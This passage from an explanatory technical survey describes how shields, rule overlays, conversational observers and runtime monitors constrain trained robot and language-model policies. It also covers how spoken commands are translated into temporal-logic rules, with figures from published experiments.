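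The shield's placement affects what the robot does instead of the forbidden action. A basic post-posed shield has one arbitrarily chosen safe action for each state and always substitutes that action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the policy give the shield a ranking of actions, so that the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe one. The table shows what the kitchen robot does under each option when the shield blocks the stove, with cereal as the arbitrary substitute.

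| Action | Original policy | Preemptive, with a mask | Post-posed, fixed substitute | Post-posed, next in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Microwave | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Cereal | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Spoken guidance | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three versions are equally safe, but the fixed substitute makes the robot pour cereal unnecessarily most mornings. A post-posed shield is easier to add to existing software, though, because it doesn't require a policy that accepts a list of forbidden actions. For continuous motion, engineers use a related component called a safety filter, which adjusts a movement instead of choosing from a list.

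### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove correctness, meaning that the robot never breaks the rule and the shield always leaves it at least one action. They also prove minimum interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if the environment, as modelled, could then force the robot to break the rule.

Minimum interference is proved by constructing, for any blocked action, an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, where taking the action leads to a violation with some probability above zero, whatever the robot does next. A more lenient shield would therefore be unsafe in a world that the designer has not ruled out. A shield with minimum interference can still intervene often. If a coarse model allows for many unlikely events, the shield has to block many actions that would have turned out fine.

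Both properties hold only if the model includes everything the real environment can do and the robot starts inside the winning region. If 3 litres a second could flow into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could make it overflow. The proof would not cover this because, in the game, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the robot. The sensors must also report the state correctly. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a robot out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot make a camera system recognise the obstacle.

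### How shields perform in simulation

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on learning agents in simulation. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or, in the larger grid, a moving opponent. In the smaller grid, it also had to avoid standing on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Only the unshielded robots incurred negative rewards. In another test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block with a shield whose only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

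In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about when a submarine must or must not surface, and the agent's score stayed about the same. In the water tank, the agents learned the best control strategy with or without a shield, but considerably sooner with one. There were no violations, as the proofs predict when a model fits its simulator. In these experiments, shielding also did not make learning worse, and usually made it faster.

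In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) report a test that is closer to the case of a frozen policy. They trained agents to play a two-player version of the game *Snake*, some with a shield and some without. They then ran each finished policy for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

| How the policy was trained | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
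|---|---|---|
| Without a shield | 870 | 913 |
| With a shield | 698 | 906 |

The policy trained without a shield won more games once the researchers added one, and it no longer lost any through collisions. The policy trained with a shield got much worse when they removed it, as Huang and Ontañón's agents did without their action mask.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield treats a one-in-a-million event as if it were certain. For a drone in gusty wind, that may rule out nearly every route. A probabilistic shield uses a model that includes how likely each event is. For each action, it calculates the risk of breaking the rule if the robot behaves as safely as possible from then on, and blocks the action if this risk exceeds a threshold. The calculation usually covers a limited number of steps, because over unlimited time even a tiny risk per step adds up to near certainty.

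Koenighofer and colleagues simulated a drone that the wind pushed off course 5% of the time. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. A shield with a risk threshold of zero made it fly all the way around the buildings. With thresholds of 3% and 5% over 20 steps, it still flew between the buildings but kept farther from the walls. It also learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield or a threshold of zero.

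A shield that limits the risk of each decision can still allow a higher risk over the whole task. If the threshold is 5% and the robot takes a 5% risk four times, the total risk is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examined a common type of shield that compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action. In a power-management task, a reckless policy reached a bad state with a probability of 0.479. The shield left that probability unchanged, whether the permitted total risk was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2.

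Heck and colleagues also proved that, when the permitted risk is above zero, no shield can always be both safe and minimally interfering. Suppose the permitted risk is 50% and a coin toss sends a robot left or right. On each side, it can choose between a safe action and one that always fails. A policy that takes the failing action on only one side, whether left or right, is acceptable because it fails half the time, but a policy that takes it on both sides always fails.

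On any one run, the shield can check the policy's choice on only one side. If it permits the failing action on both sides, it lets through the policy that always fails, and if it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with an acceptable policy. The theorem applies to shields that have to work with any policy. If the policy is frozen, an engineer could in principle look up its choice on both sides beforehand.

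Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that are safe but sometimes stricter than necessary. One version starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the policy's past choices and permits each one only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. In the power-management task, this shield held the risk to 0.010, 0.050 and 0.097 under the three limits. In a slippery corridor with a pit, a policy's risk of 0.125 was already below the limit of 0.2, but a classical shield permitted only 2% of the policy's actions, while the new shield permitted 97%.

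Probabilistic logic shields have no threshold. They multiply each action's probability by the chance that the action is safe, and then rescale:

π′(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a).

The designer writes logical rules, such as "using the stove is unsafe if a towel is on the burner", and the robot's sensors supply the probability that each condition holds. If the camera software puts the chance of a towel at 50%, the probability that the robot chooses the stove falls from 0.60 to 0.43, and the probability that it chooses the microwave rises from 0.25 to 0.36. If the software is certain whether a towel is there, the result is the same as with an action mask. If it is uncertain, this method, like Advise, cannot rule the stove out.

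### When the probabilities are unknown

Designers rarely know exactly how often a wheel slips. They can estimate it from trials, but any error in the estimate affects the shield's decisions. If a robot crosses a wet tile 100 times without slipping, the estimated chance of a slip is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. After 1,000 such crossings, it still extends to about 0.4%.

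In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) try every action in every state many times in a simulator and compute an interval for the probability of each outcome. They then build a shield that keeps the overall risk below the limit even under the most harmful probabilities the intervals permit. This guarantee holds with the joint confidence level of the intervals, which was 95% in their experiments.

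One study compared robust shields with shields built on plain estimates in three simulated tasks, including versions of Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The shields built on plain estimates often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it, except in the slippery version of Pac-Man, where the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could. However, the robust shields earned lower rewards until more data came in.

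*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that starts without a model of the system. The program learns a model from the agent's experience during training and keeps rebuilding the shield from that model. To let the agent explore, the shield permits untried actions, so some violations still happen. The number of training runs with undesired behaviour fell by about 77% in a car-racing simulation, but only by about 20% in a grid world (from 6,996 to 5,623). These reductions are experimental results, and the formal safety guarantee applies only once the learned model covers everything the system can do.

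### Tools for building shields

Few machine-learning researchers have used shields, partly because building one requires specialist knowledge. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents tempestpy, a programming library that reduces this work to a few lines of Python. The programmer supplies a model, a rule and a risk threshold, and the library calculates and stores the risk of every action in every state. While the robot runs, the library looks up the current state and either gives the policy a list of permitted actions or replaces a risky choice. If every action exceeds the threshold, the library permits the least risky one.

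The programmer still has to write the model, along with a function that translates the robot's observations into the model's states. Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically for a set of simple grid worlds and plan to do the same for Isaac Lab, a robot simulator. For now, the library has to list every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

Because the library stores the risks separately from the threshold, a programmer can change the threshold without recalculating the risks. A command such as "be more careful" could therefore take effect immediately if the robot's software translated it into a lower threshold. Pranger and Könighofer did not test this with users.

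### What happens when the user adds a rule

A new rule usually requires a new calculation, because a classical shield is computed before the robot starts work. The calculation time depends mostly on the number of states and how far ahead the program looks.

| Source | What the program computed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Shield for the water tank | under 1 second |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Shield for the 15 × 9 grid | 0.6 seconds |
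| Alshiekh and colleagues | Shields for the 9 × 9 grid and the car | 2 seconds each |
| Heck and colleagues | Lowest achievable risk for every state, in models of up to about 87,000 states | under 1 second |
| Könighofer and colleagues, citing earlier work | Shield for a multi-agent game, 10 steps ahead | about 6 hours |
| Könighofer and colleagues | Risks for the next decision only in *Snake*, 17 steps ahead | under 1 second |

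The last row is an online shield, which avoids the long calculation by analysing only the situations the robot could soon reach. While the robot carries out one action, such as driving down a corridor, the program calculates the risks of the options at the next junction. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst, and the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues give no upper bound on the time, so the robot must be able to wait for the result. They designed the method for large or changing environments, but it might also suit new rules, since there is no stored shield for a new rule to make outdated.

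A two-second delay would be acceptable for most spoken commands, but a six-hour delay would not. These times don't include writing the model, which has to represent whatever the command refers to. If the model of the kitchen contains no towel, the program cannot compute a shield for a rule about towels.

The robot can follow a one-step version of the new rule immediately, but it may then act too late. Suppose the user of the delivery robot says, "Always keep two cells away from the stairs." At speed 3 with 6 free cells, the designer's shield and a one-step version of the user's rule both let the robot move 3 cells. It then has 3 cells left and can slow only to speed 2, so it ends up one cell from the edge. The designer's shield still prevents a fall, but the robot has broken the user's rule. A recomputed shield would have made it brake one step earlier.

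A robot can obey "Don't use the stove" without looking ahead, because using the stove is itself the violation and the robot can comply at the last moment as long as another action is available. For directives of this kind, a one-step rule that checks only the current situation gives the same protection as a full shield, without the model or the wait that a full shield requires.

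## How do rule overlays turn a command into a new policy?

When an action mask forbids the stove, the kitchen robot mostly uses the microwave. But the person who says "don't use the stove" may want to cook the oatmeal themselves while the robot talks them through it, or they may want cereal more often. A mask cannot encode either wish because it can only remove options. An overlay can also raise an action's probability or move probability from one action to another.

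Researchers at Yale University and the University of Colorado Boulder developed this method in *Interactive Policy Shaping for Human-Robot Collaboration with Transparent Matrix Overlays*.

### From a rule to new probabilities

An overlay has a condition and an effect. In "if a child is in the kitchen, don't use the stove", the child's presence is the condition and the ban is the effect. The condition is a predicate, a true-or-false statement about the situation. "Don't use the stove" on its own is a rule whose condition is always true.

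In outline, each decision has four steps:

1. The frozen policy computes a probability for every action in the current state.
2. The program tests the condition of each overlay.
3. Where a condition holds, the program lowers, moves or raises the probabilities of the actions that the rule names.
4. The robot chooses its next action from the altered probabilities.

When a robot has a limited number of states, one can write its policy as a matrix, with a row for each state and a column for each action. An overlay then works like a transparent sheet on top of that table. It changes the numbers in some rows, while the ones underneath stay as they were. Suppose the kitchen policy takes no notice of children, so its two rows are identical. With the rule about the child in force, they become:

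| State | Stove | Microwave | Cereal | Spoken guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No child in the kitchen | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Child in the kitchen | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The ban starts when the child walks in and ends when the child leaves, without a new command. If the camera misses the child, the condition stays false and the ban never starts.

### Prohibitory, transfer and permissive overlays

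The method has three kinds of overlay. A prohibitory overlay lowers the probability of actions that match the rule. A transfer overlay moves one action's probability to another action. A permissive overlay raises the probability of matching actions. The table shows one of each applied to the kitchen policy. The factor of five for cereal is only an illustration.

| Action | Frozen policy | Prohibitory: no stove | Transfer: stove to spoken guidance | Permissive: cereal × 5 |
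|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.429 |
| Microwave | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.179 |
| Cereal | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.357 |
| Spoken guidance | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.65 | 0.036 |

The prohibitory column is the familiar action mask. However, the published method reduces an action's probability according to how far the action satisfies the rule, so the probability may stay above zero. If an overlay multiplied the stove's weight by 0.1, its probability after rescaling would be 0.06 / 0.46, or 0.13. Over five breakfasts, the robot would have about an even chance of using the stove at least once. Only a weight of zero guarantees that the robot won't select the action while the condition tests true.

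Transfer is useful when the robot has learned one way of doing a task and the user wants an equivalent one. The paper's example is a robot that switches from doing a task itself to guiding the user through it in words. In the kitchen, transfer adds the stove action's probability of 0.60 to spoken guidance's 0.05, giving 0.65, and leaves the other two actions' probabilities unchanged. The total stays the same, so no rescaling is needed.

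A transfer relies less on the policy's original probabilities than a mask does. The mask leaves the robot most likely to use the microwave, which was originally the second most likely action, while the transfer makes it most likely to take the action that was originally least likely. That is right if the user knows the alternative is suitable. Unlike a mask or multiplication, a transfer could even give probability to an action that started at zero, such as using a toaster. The robot would still need a working routine for the toaster, and its policy might have had no useful training in what to do next.

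The effect of a permissive overlay depends on how the robot chooses an action from its probabilities. If it samples, it pours cereal on more than a third of mornings instead of a tenth. If it always takes the most likely action, it still uses the stove, which has a probability of 0.429. The factor would have to exceed six for cereal to become the most likely action. A permissive overlay also leaves the stove available, so it suits "I'd like cereal more often" but not "the burner is leaking gas".

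### When several overlays apply

Overlays are modular, and a user can stack them. If the user can switch ten rules on and off independently, one trained policy allows up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

Some combinations of rules give the same result in any order. For example, forbidding the stove multiplies its weight by zero, and favouring cereal multiplies its weight by five. In either order, the result is 0 for the stove, 0.31 for the microwave, 0.63 for cereal and 0.06 for spoken guidance.

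Transfers are different because the amount of probability they move depends on what earlier rules have left. The next table pairs a transfer with a ban on the action that loses probability, and then with a ban on the action that gains it.

| Order of the rules | Stove | Microwave | Cereal | Spoken guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the stove, then move its probability to spoken guidance | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
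| Move the stove's probability to spoken guidance, then forbid the stove | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Forbid the microwave, then move the stove's probability to it | 0 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Move the stove's probability to the microwave, then forbid the microwave | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In the top row, the ban leaves nothing to transfer, so the robot mostly chooses the microwave even though the user asked for spoken guidance. The third row is worse, because the transfer brings back an action the user has forbidden, and the robot chooses it 80% of the time.

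Applying all transfers before all bans avoids both problems. The designer's own constraints should come last, so that no overlay can restore an action they exclude. The order of the transfers still matters when they form a chain. If one rule moves the stove's probability to the microwave and another moves the microwave's probability to cereal, cereal ends up with 0.95 in that order and 0.35 in the reverse order.

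The published algorithm lists prohibitory overlays first, then transfer overlays, then permissive ones, but this doesn't establish the order in which the program applies them. If it applies all the overlays of one kind before moving to the next, a complete ban on the stove would leave nothing to transfer later. If the three kinds are alternative branches, and the program takes the branch that matches each overlay it reaches, the result depends on the order of the overlays in the stack. An engineer building such a system has to choose an order and test it with pairs of rules such as a ban and a transfer that both apply to the stove.

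### Switching rules off and reading them back

Each overlay is a separate rule, so the user can withdraw one and keep the others. If the user has said "don't use the stove" and "I'd like more cereal", lifting the stove ban gives the values in the permissive column of the earlier table, with cereal still at 0.357.

An overlay is inactive if the user has withdrawn it or if its condition is false. The paper's case studies chart when each overlay was active, so a reader can match a change in the robot's behaviour to the rule that caused it.

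The same rules also give a short description of the robot's current strategy, which the weights of a neural network do not. Someone who enters the kitchen halfway through breakfast could read "no stove while a child is here" and "explain stove tasks instead of doing them" and know why the robot is talking rather than cooking.

But the list covers only the changes to the policy. It explains why the robot avoided the stove, but not why it then preferred the microwave to cereal, because that preference comes from the underlying network. The list describes the robot's behaviour more completely when the overlays determine more of it.

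### The breakfast demonstrations

The researchers demonstrated overlays on a task in which a person and a robot prepare a breakfast that matches the person's preferences, both in simulation and with a physical robot. The main dish was cereal or one of six kinds of oatmeal, and the side was one of five microwaveable foods, which makes 35 possible meals. The physical robot located the ingredients by their colour. The person spoke commands that followed set templates, and a simple language model matched each command to a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language.

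Three case studies compare the sequence of actions the original policy predicted with the sequence when overlays are applied. The altered sequences also include corrective actions, so the overlays may not explain every difference.

These demonstrations show that spoken rules can redirect a trained policy during a multi-step task, including on real hardware. The researchers call them proofs of concept, and the paper's abstract mentions no trial with outside users. Three case studies cannot show how often a newcomer would get the behaviour they asked for, or whether people would choose the right kind of overlay. For example, a person who says "don't use the stove" when they mean "let me do it" would get a rule that bans the action instead of one that transfers it to them.

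### From kitchen actions to conversation

The Grounded Observer applies the same three kinds of overlay to what a robot says. Ramnauth and colleagues built it for social robots that use a large language model to converse. Each action is a whole reply, and an overlay might forbid medical advice, shift the robot from reciting facts to asking a question, or favour encouragement when the user is struggling.

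On paper, the rule for choosing a reply is the action mask again. In practice, no program can list every possible reply and cross out the bad ones. The system therefore lets the model propose one reply at a time and checks it before the robot speaks:

1. The base model, which generates the conversation, proposes a reply.
2. Small programs measure features of the reply, such as its length and tone. Some also measure the conversation so far, for example how often the robot has ignored a signal from the user.
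3. Each overlay compares the features with its rule. It returns a score for the size of any deviation and a short description, such as "tone too formal for a frustrated user".
4. The observer combines the results. It approves a good reply. If a reply is slightly off, the robot may say it anyway while the base model receives advice for its next turn. If a reply is far off, the base model has to write a new one, with the description as guidance.
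5. After a limited number of attempts, the robot can fall back on a safe response that the designers prepared for that kind of situation.

The guidance changes the base model's input but not its weights, so each new attempt comes from a somewhat different distribution. If the model tried again without guidance, this would be the same redrawing procedure that gives an action mask its probabilities.

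The observer can also reject a reply that has passed every individual check, either because its measurements are too uncertain, for instance when the user's intention is unclear, or because two overlays conflict. The robot can then ask a question or use a prepared response instead of guessing.

### How strict should a rule be?

Each overlay has a setting called rigidity, which determines how large a deviation the observer tolerates. Ramnauth and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that the robot must respond with empathy when a user is frustrated. One program estimates the user's frustration, f, from the conversation, and another gives the proposed reply an empathy score, e. Both run from 0 to 1. When f reaches a set threshold, e should be at least τ. The deviation is

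δ = τ − e,

and the observer accepts the reply if δ is no larger than a tolerance ε. High rigidity means a small ε.

In their example, the user's frustration is 0.82 and the required empathy score τ is 0.50.

| Empathy score of the reply | Deviation | Tolerance of 0.05 | Tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.03 | accept, perhaps with advice for the next reply | reject and regenerate |
| 0.21 | 0.29 | reject and regenerate | reject and regenerate |

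A designer would choose high rigidity for a rule against harmful content and low rigidity for a rule about style. High rigidity takes more time because the model has to rewrite more replies, and its usefulness depends on how accurate the score is. If the empathy score is typically off by 0.05, a tolerance of 0.01 will reject some good replies and accept some bad ones.

The Grounded Observer offers no absolute guarantee. A mask on "cook on the stove" blocks an action that the software can identify exactly, but no program can identify an unkind sentence with the same certainty, so a high-rigidity overlay against unkindness only approximates a ban. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that the system can fail without warning if it misidentifies a user's mood or the social setting.

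They also propose two refinements. One would tighten a rule as the conversation nears a limit. For example, a tutoring robot could give blunt corrections at first, but only gentle ones after it had criticised the student several times in a row. The other would add lookahead, much as a shield does, by using a second model to simulate the user's likely next replies and reject a sentence that sounds harmless now but often leads to a crisis.

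### Small talk

The first test of the observer was small talk, which language models tend to do badly because their training favours thorough, helpful answers. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) began by measuring this problem in *More than Chit-Chat*. Three volunteers held 150 text conversations with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2. Each model was told in one sentence to act as a friendly companion who makes casual small talk. Two annotators then rated the replies without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

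On a five-point scale of wordiness, the models averaged 4.55 and the people 1.23. The models were much more specific (4.54 against 1.66) and less coherent (1.88 against 4.56). They got worse as a conversation went on, with wordiness rising by about a tenth of a point per turn. The initial instruction was not enough to keep the models to small talk.

The researchers then added an observer, a second copy of GPT-3.5 that received measurements of each reply instead of the reply itself.

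| Quality | What the program measured |
|---|---|
| Brevity | Number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces |
| Tone | Sentiment score from −1 to +1 |
| Specificity | Number of names and descriptive words |
| Coherence | Change in information content from the previous reply |
| Offers of help | Similarity to words such as "help" and "assist" |

The tone score, C, shows how a social norm can become something a program can test:

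C = w_H × H + (1/n) × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ).

H is the sentiment of the whole reply, s₁ to sₙ are the sentiments of its n sentences, and the w's are weights that the researchers estimated from the earlier conversations. A reply failed if it scored −0.75 or lower.

The volunteers held 50 more conversations with this system. The observer sent advice about 106 of the 250 replies (42.4%) but let the robot's software use those replies. It forced the model to rewrite only 14 (5.6%), allowing up to three attempts each. To avoid long pauses, the researchers had made forced rewrites rare, partly by leaving them to chance, so some poor replies could get through. Even so, the replies moved closer to the volunteers' own style on brevity, tone, specificity and coherence, and varied less from one conversation to the next.

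Next, 25 people talked with Jibo, a small tabletop robot, three times with the observer and three times without it. Without the observer, 21 of them complained that the robot's replies were long-winded and too eager to help. With it, 23 described the replies with words such as "natural" or "relevant". Another 100 people watched videos of five of these participants and rated the robot on ten-point scales. They rated it 1.84 points higher with the observer for casual conversation, 1.53 for human-likeness, 1.50 for naturalness and 1.01 for responsiveness.

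The results support checking replies throughout a conversation, at least with GPT-3.5. However, the study compared this with a one-sentence instruction. A more careful prompt might have narrowed the gap, but the study did not test one.

### A week at home

In a later study, *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025) placed Jibo in the homes of 25 autistic adults for about a week so that they could practise small talk. The robot ran 225 sessions without supervision. It began a conversation only when the moment seemed suitable, and skipped the session if its camera detected two or more people and its microphone picked up live conversation rather than a television.

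This time the observer required far more rewrites. The counts of first, second and third rewrites show how many attempts the robot's 9,870 replies took.

| Result of the checks | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as first written | 3,455 | 35% |
| Accepted after one rewrite | 4,343 | 44% |
| Accepted after two rewrites | 1,974 | 20% |
| Needed a third rewrite | 98 | 1% |

The observer's guidance made a large difference. Only 1% of cases needed a third rewrite. If the model had retried at random, with a 65% chance of failing each time, 27% (0.65³) would have needed one, or more if some moments in a conversation were harder than others. The system allowed no more than three rewrites, so we cannot tell from the counts whether the 98 replies that were rewritten a third time met the rules.

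Correcting one fault can cause another. Most of the rejected first attempts were too long or too specific. The model overcorrected and became too terse, so the most common fault in its rewrites was poor coherence. Rules overlaid on conversation can interact this way even when no two of them contradict each other.

A reply could also pass the checks by being short, cheerful and general even when the robot had misunderstood the user. One participant mentioned feeding a cat called Cheddar, and the robot began asking about cheese.

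Over the week, the share of conversations that participants started rose from 34% in the first session to 64% in the last, and the share of turns in which they made eye contact with the robot rose from 24% to 51%. Ramnauth and colleagues make no strong claim that the training caused these changes, because the study had no control group and people may simply have got used to the robot. The study also didn't test the robot without an observer, so these figures don't show how much the overlays contributed. The rewrite counts are better evidence of that, but they come from GPT-3.5, and a newer model might need fewer corrections.

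### Calming children at school

The third deployment put a robot in a school room where children go to calm down after becoming angry or distressed. It ran for a month in New York City public schools (Ramnauth, *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Therapy*). The robot could make small talk, lead breathing exercises, help a child explore the surroundings, or draw and tell stories with the child.

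The system had two levels of observers. At the lower level, each activity had its own observer and overlays, which controlled the robot's wording and pace. An upper observer decided which activity was suitable, or whether the robot should stay silent. If a child became fixated on one subject, the upper observer could switch from conversation to a breathing activity. If a child repeatedly refused to answer, it could stop the robot from asking. When something fails, engineers can check separately whether the robot chose the wrong activity or carried out the right one badly.

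The designers had prepared most of the activities' content in advance, so the observers mainly regulated timing. Regenerating a reply therefore had different consequences. In the small-talk study, several people took the pauses for thoughtfulness, but a distressed child may take the same pause for indifference and become more upset. A rule that improves the wording can therefore do harm if it delays the reply.

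Ramnauth and colleagues describe the school system's design and the lessons from it, but they give no figures for how quickly the children recovered. They present all three deployments as demonstrations that the approach can work in real settings, not as proof that it outperforms other methods.

### Who wrote the rules?

In all three deployments, designers wrote nearly all the rules before anyone spoke to the robot. They took the criteria for small talk from research on conversation and set the numerical limits using recorded dialogues. In the home study, each participant chose the robot's location and a daily training period of up to three hours, but the researchers decided what counted as good small talk.

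The designers' rule got in the way of anyone who wanted a deeper conversation. As the week went on, many participants gave longer and more detailed answers, which Ramnauth and colleagues interpreted as a sign of growing comfort. But the observer assessed the participants' replies as well as the robot's, and the robot told people to be briefer or less specific. Nine participants felt that they had soon run out of small-talk topics.

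The breakfast robot gave its user more control because a spoken command could activate an overlay during the task. But the researchers had already decided which forms of command the robot would recognise and which rules those commands could produce.

Ramnauth and colleagues suggest that a conversational robot could treat a user's feedback as a temporary overlay, but they have not tested this. A complaint such as "you talk too much" might lower the limit on length or make that limit more rigid, starting with the next reply. The robot would have to recognise which rule the complaint was about, how far to change it, and when the change should end.

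## How does a spoken command become a rule the robot can check?

The breakfast robot could turn a spoken command into an overlay only if the sentence fitted a template its designers had written. People phrase commands in many other ways, and a misunderstood command can be harder to notice than an ignored one because the robot still changes its behaviour.

A user might tell a robot, "Don't go near the stove while the pot is on it." Software has to turn the speech into text and the text into a formal rule. It then has to connect the rule's terms to things the sensors can detect, and check the rule while the robot works. Ideally, the robot also tells the user what it has understood.

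### Writing the rule down

As if-then logic, the directive becomes

IF on(pot, stove) THEN forbid every action that would bring the robot near the stove.

The obvious translation into temporal logic is

G(on(pot, stove) → ¬near(robot, stove)),

or "at all times, if the pot is on the stove, the robot is not near it". This is stricter than the if-then rule. If someone puts the pot down while the robot is working at the stove, the formula is false at once, although the robot has done nothing. If a classical shield's model lets a person put the pot down at any moment, the shield can guarantee this formula only by keeping the robot away from the stove altogether.

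"Go near" describes a movement, so a closer translation is

G((on(pot, stove) ∧ ¬near(robot, stove)) → X ¬near(robot, stove)).

In words, if the pot is on the stove and the robot is not near it, the robot is still not near it at the next step. A translator could also mistake "while" for "until" and produce

¬near(robot, stove) U ¬on(pot, stove).

The table compares the three formulas, assuming that the pot is on the stove and the robot is elsewhere when the person speaks.

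| What happens next | Never be near while the pot is on | Never approach while the pot is on | Stay away until the pot comes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pot comes off and goes back on, then the robot drives up | broken | broken | kept |
| The pot comes off, the robot starts work at the stove, then someone puts the pot back | broken | kept | kept |
| The pot never comes off and the robot stays away | kept | kept | broken, because U requires the pot to come off eventually |

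All three are valid temporal logic, so a program that checks only the syntax would accept any of them.

### Templates and grammars

With a suitable template, the breakfast robot's software could turn the stove directive into this Prolog rule:

forbidden(move_to(P)) :- on(pot, stove), near(P, stove).

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule means that the robot may not move to a place P if the pot is on the stove and P is near it. A given sentence always produces the same rule, and designers can check each template in advance. But "Keep clear of the cooker when there's a pot on it" produces no rule unless someone foresaw that wording. When no template matches, the robot can at least tell the user.

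A grammar is more flexible because it combines smaller parts. *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (Connell, 2019) uses a grammar to let people program a small forklift robot by talking to it. The grammar also helps with speech recognition, because it restricts the recogniser to sentences that make sense for the robot. When a speaker with a foreign accent says "pick up the block", the recogniser never returns "peacock the block". It could still confuse "pot" with "pan" in a kitchen, where both words make sense.

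The software parses each sentence into a tree, extracts the important words, and builds a rule with a trigger and a response. For a prohibition, the rule triggers when the robot considers an action. After a user told the robot never to grab a person, it responded to any command to do so by objecting aloud and dropping the task.

The robot could not reliably recognise people, so the user told it the missing facts aloud. After hearing that a girl is a person and that Mary is a girl, the robot refused to grab Mary. Users can teach synonyms in the same way, so "cooker means stove" would make the failed command above work. They can also tell the robot to refuse orders from a particular person. Connell demonstrated all this in a video but did not measure how often the robot misunderstood.

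### Language models that write temporal logic

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, used a language model, GPT-4, to translate a wider range of sentences. One of their examples is "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge":

1. The model picks out the phrases that refer to things and matches each to an item in a fixed vocabulary.
2. It replaces the phrases with letters, giving "Don't pick up A before putting B in C".
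3. It translates the simplified sentence into ¬is_grabbed(A) U is_in(B, C).
4. The program puts the items back, giving ¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer).

A user might want to check two differences between the sentence and the formula. The formula changes the fridge to a freezer, and its U operator requires the robot to put the fish away eventually, while the sentence only specifies what must happen first. In a longer example, the same paper uses the "weak until" operator, W, which drops that requirement.

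The program joins all the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton. Before each action, a monitor uses the automaton to check whether the action would break a rule. If it would, the monitor blocks the action, and GPT-4 explains the violation to a second copy of GPT-4, the planner, which chooses again. Unlike a shield for safety rules alone, the monitor can also enforce a rule such as "put the mail on the office table later", because it treats "done" as an action and blocks it until the mail is there.

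Yang and colleagues tested the system in a household simulator with one to five rules at a time. One set of tests had only rules about the order of visiting rooms, while the other also had rules about objects. "Safe" means the robot broke no rule.

| How the planner received the rules | Rooms: task done | Rooms: safe | Objects: task done | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
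| In the prompt, as first worded | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| In the prompt, reworded precisely by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Through the monitor, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Through the monitor, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Precise wording in the prompt made little difference, so ambiguous English was not the planner's main problem. The monitor helped much more, even with unchecked formulas. Mistranslated rules still let some violations through and stopped the robot from finishing tasks it could have done safely, but checking the formulas solved both problems.

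The researchers then tested a four-legged Spot robot in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. With up to ten expert-checked rules, it finished 98% of its tasks and broke no rule. A planner with the same rules in its prompt was safe in only 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five rules. When a task contradicted the rules, the monitored robot stopped safely.

The monitor's guarantee, like a shield's, depends on correct sensing. In these tests, the simulator and the robot's software supplied each predicate's truth value, so the 100% rates are little evidence of how the monitor handles perception errors. Experts in temporal logic wrote all the rules, and a household user would phrase them less carefully.

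### Smaller translators and a fixed set of answers

Newer work replaces free text generation with multiple-choice questions. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier with 421 million parameters, small enough to run on a robot. One version answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. Another builds the formula level by level, choosing a symbol for each open position. For the simplest form of the stove rule, it would choose G, then →, then on(pot, stove) and ¬, then near(robot, stove).

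The classifier always produces a well-formed formula, but the formula may have the wrong meaning. A wrong choice at the top, such as U ("until") instead of G ("always"), also affects everything below it. On a new set of instructions for a mine rover, the best language model fine-tuned on the same data made 3.6 times as many errors as the classifier, which used about a tenth of the time and energy. An answer counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula.

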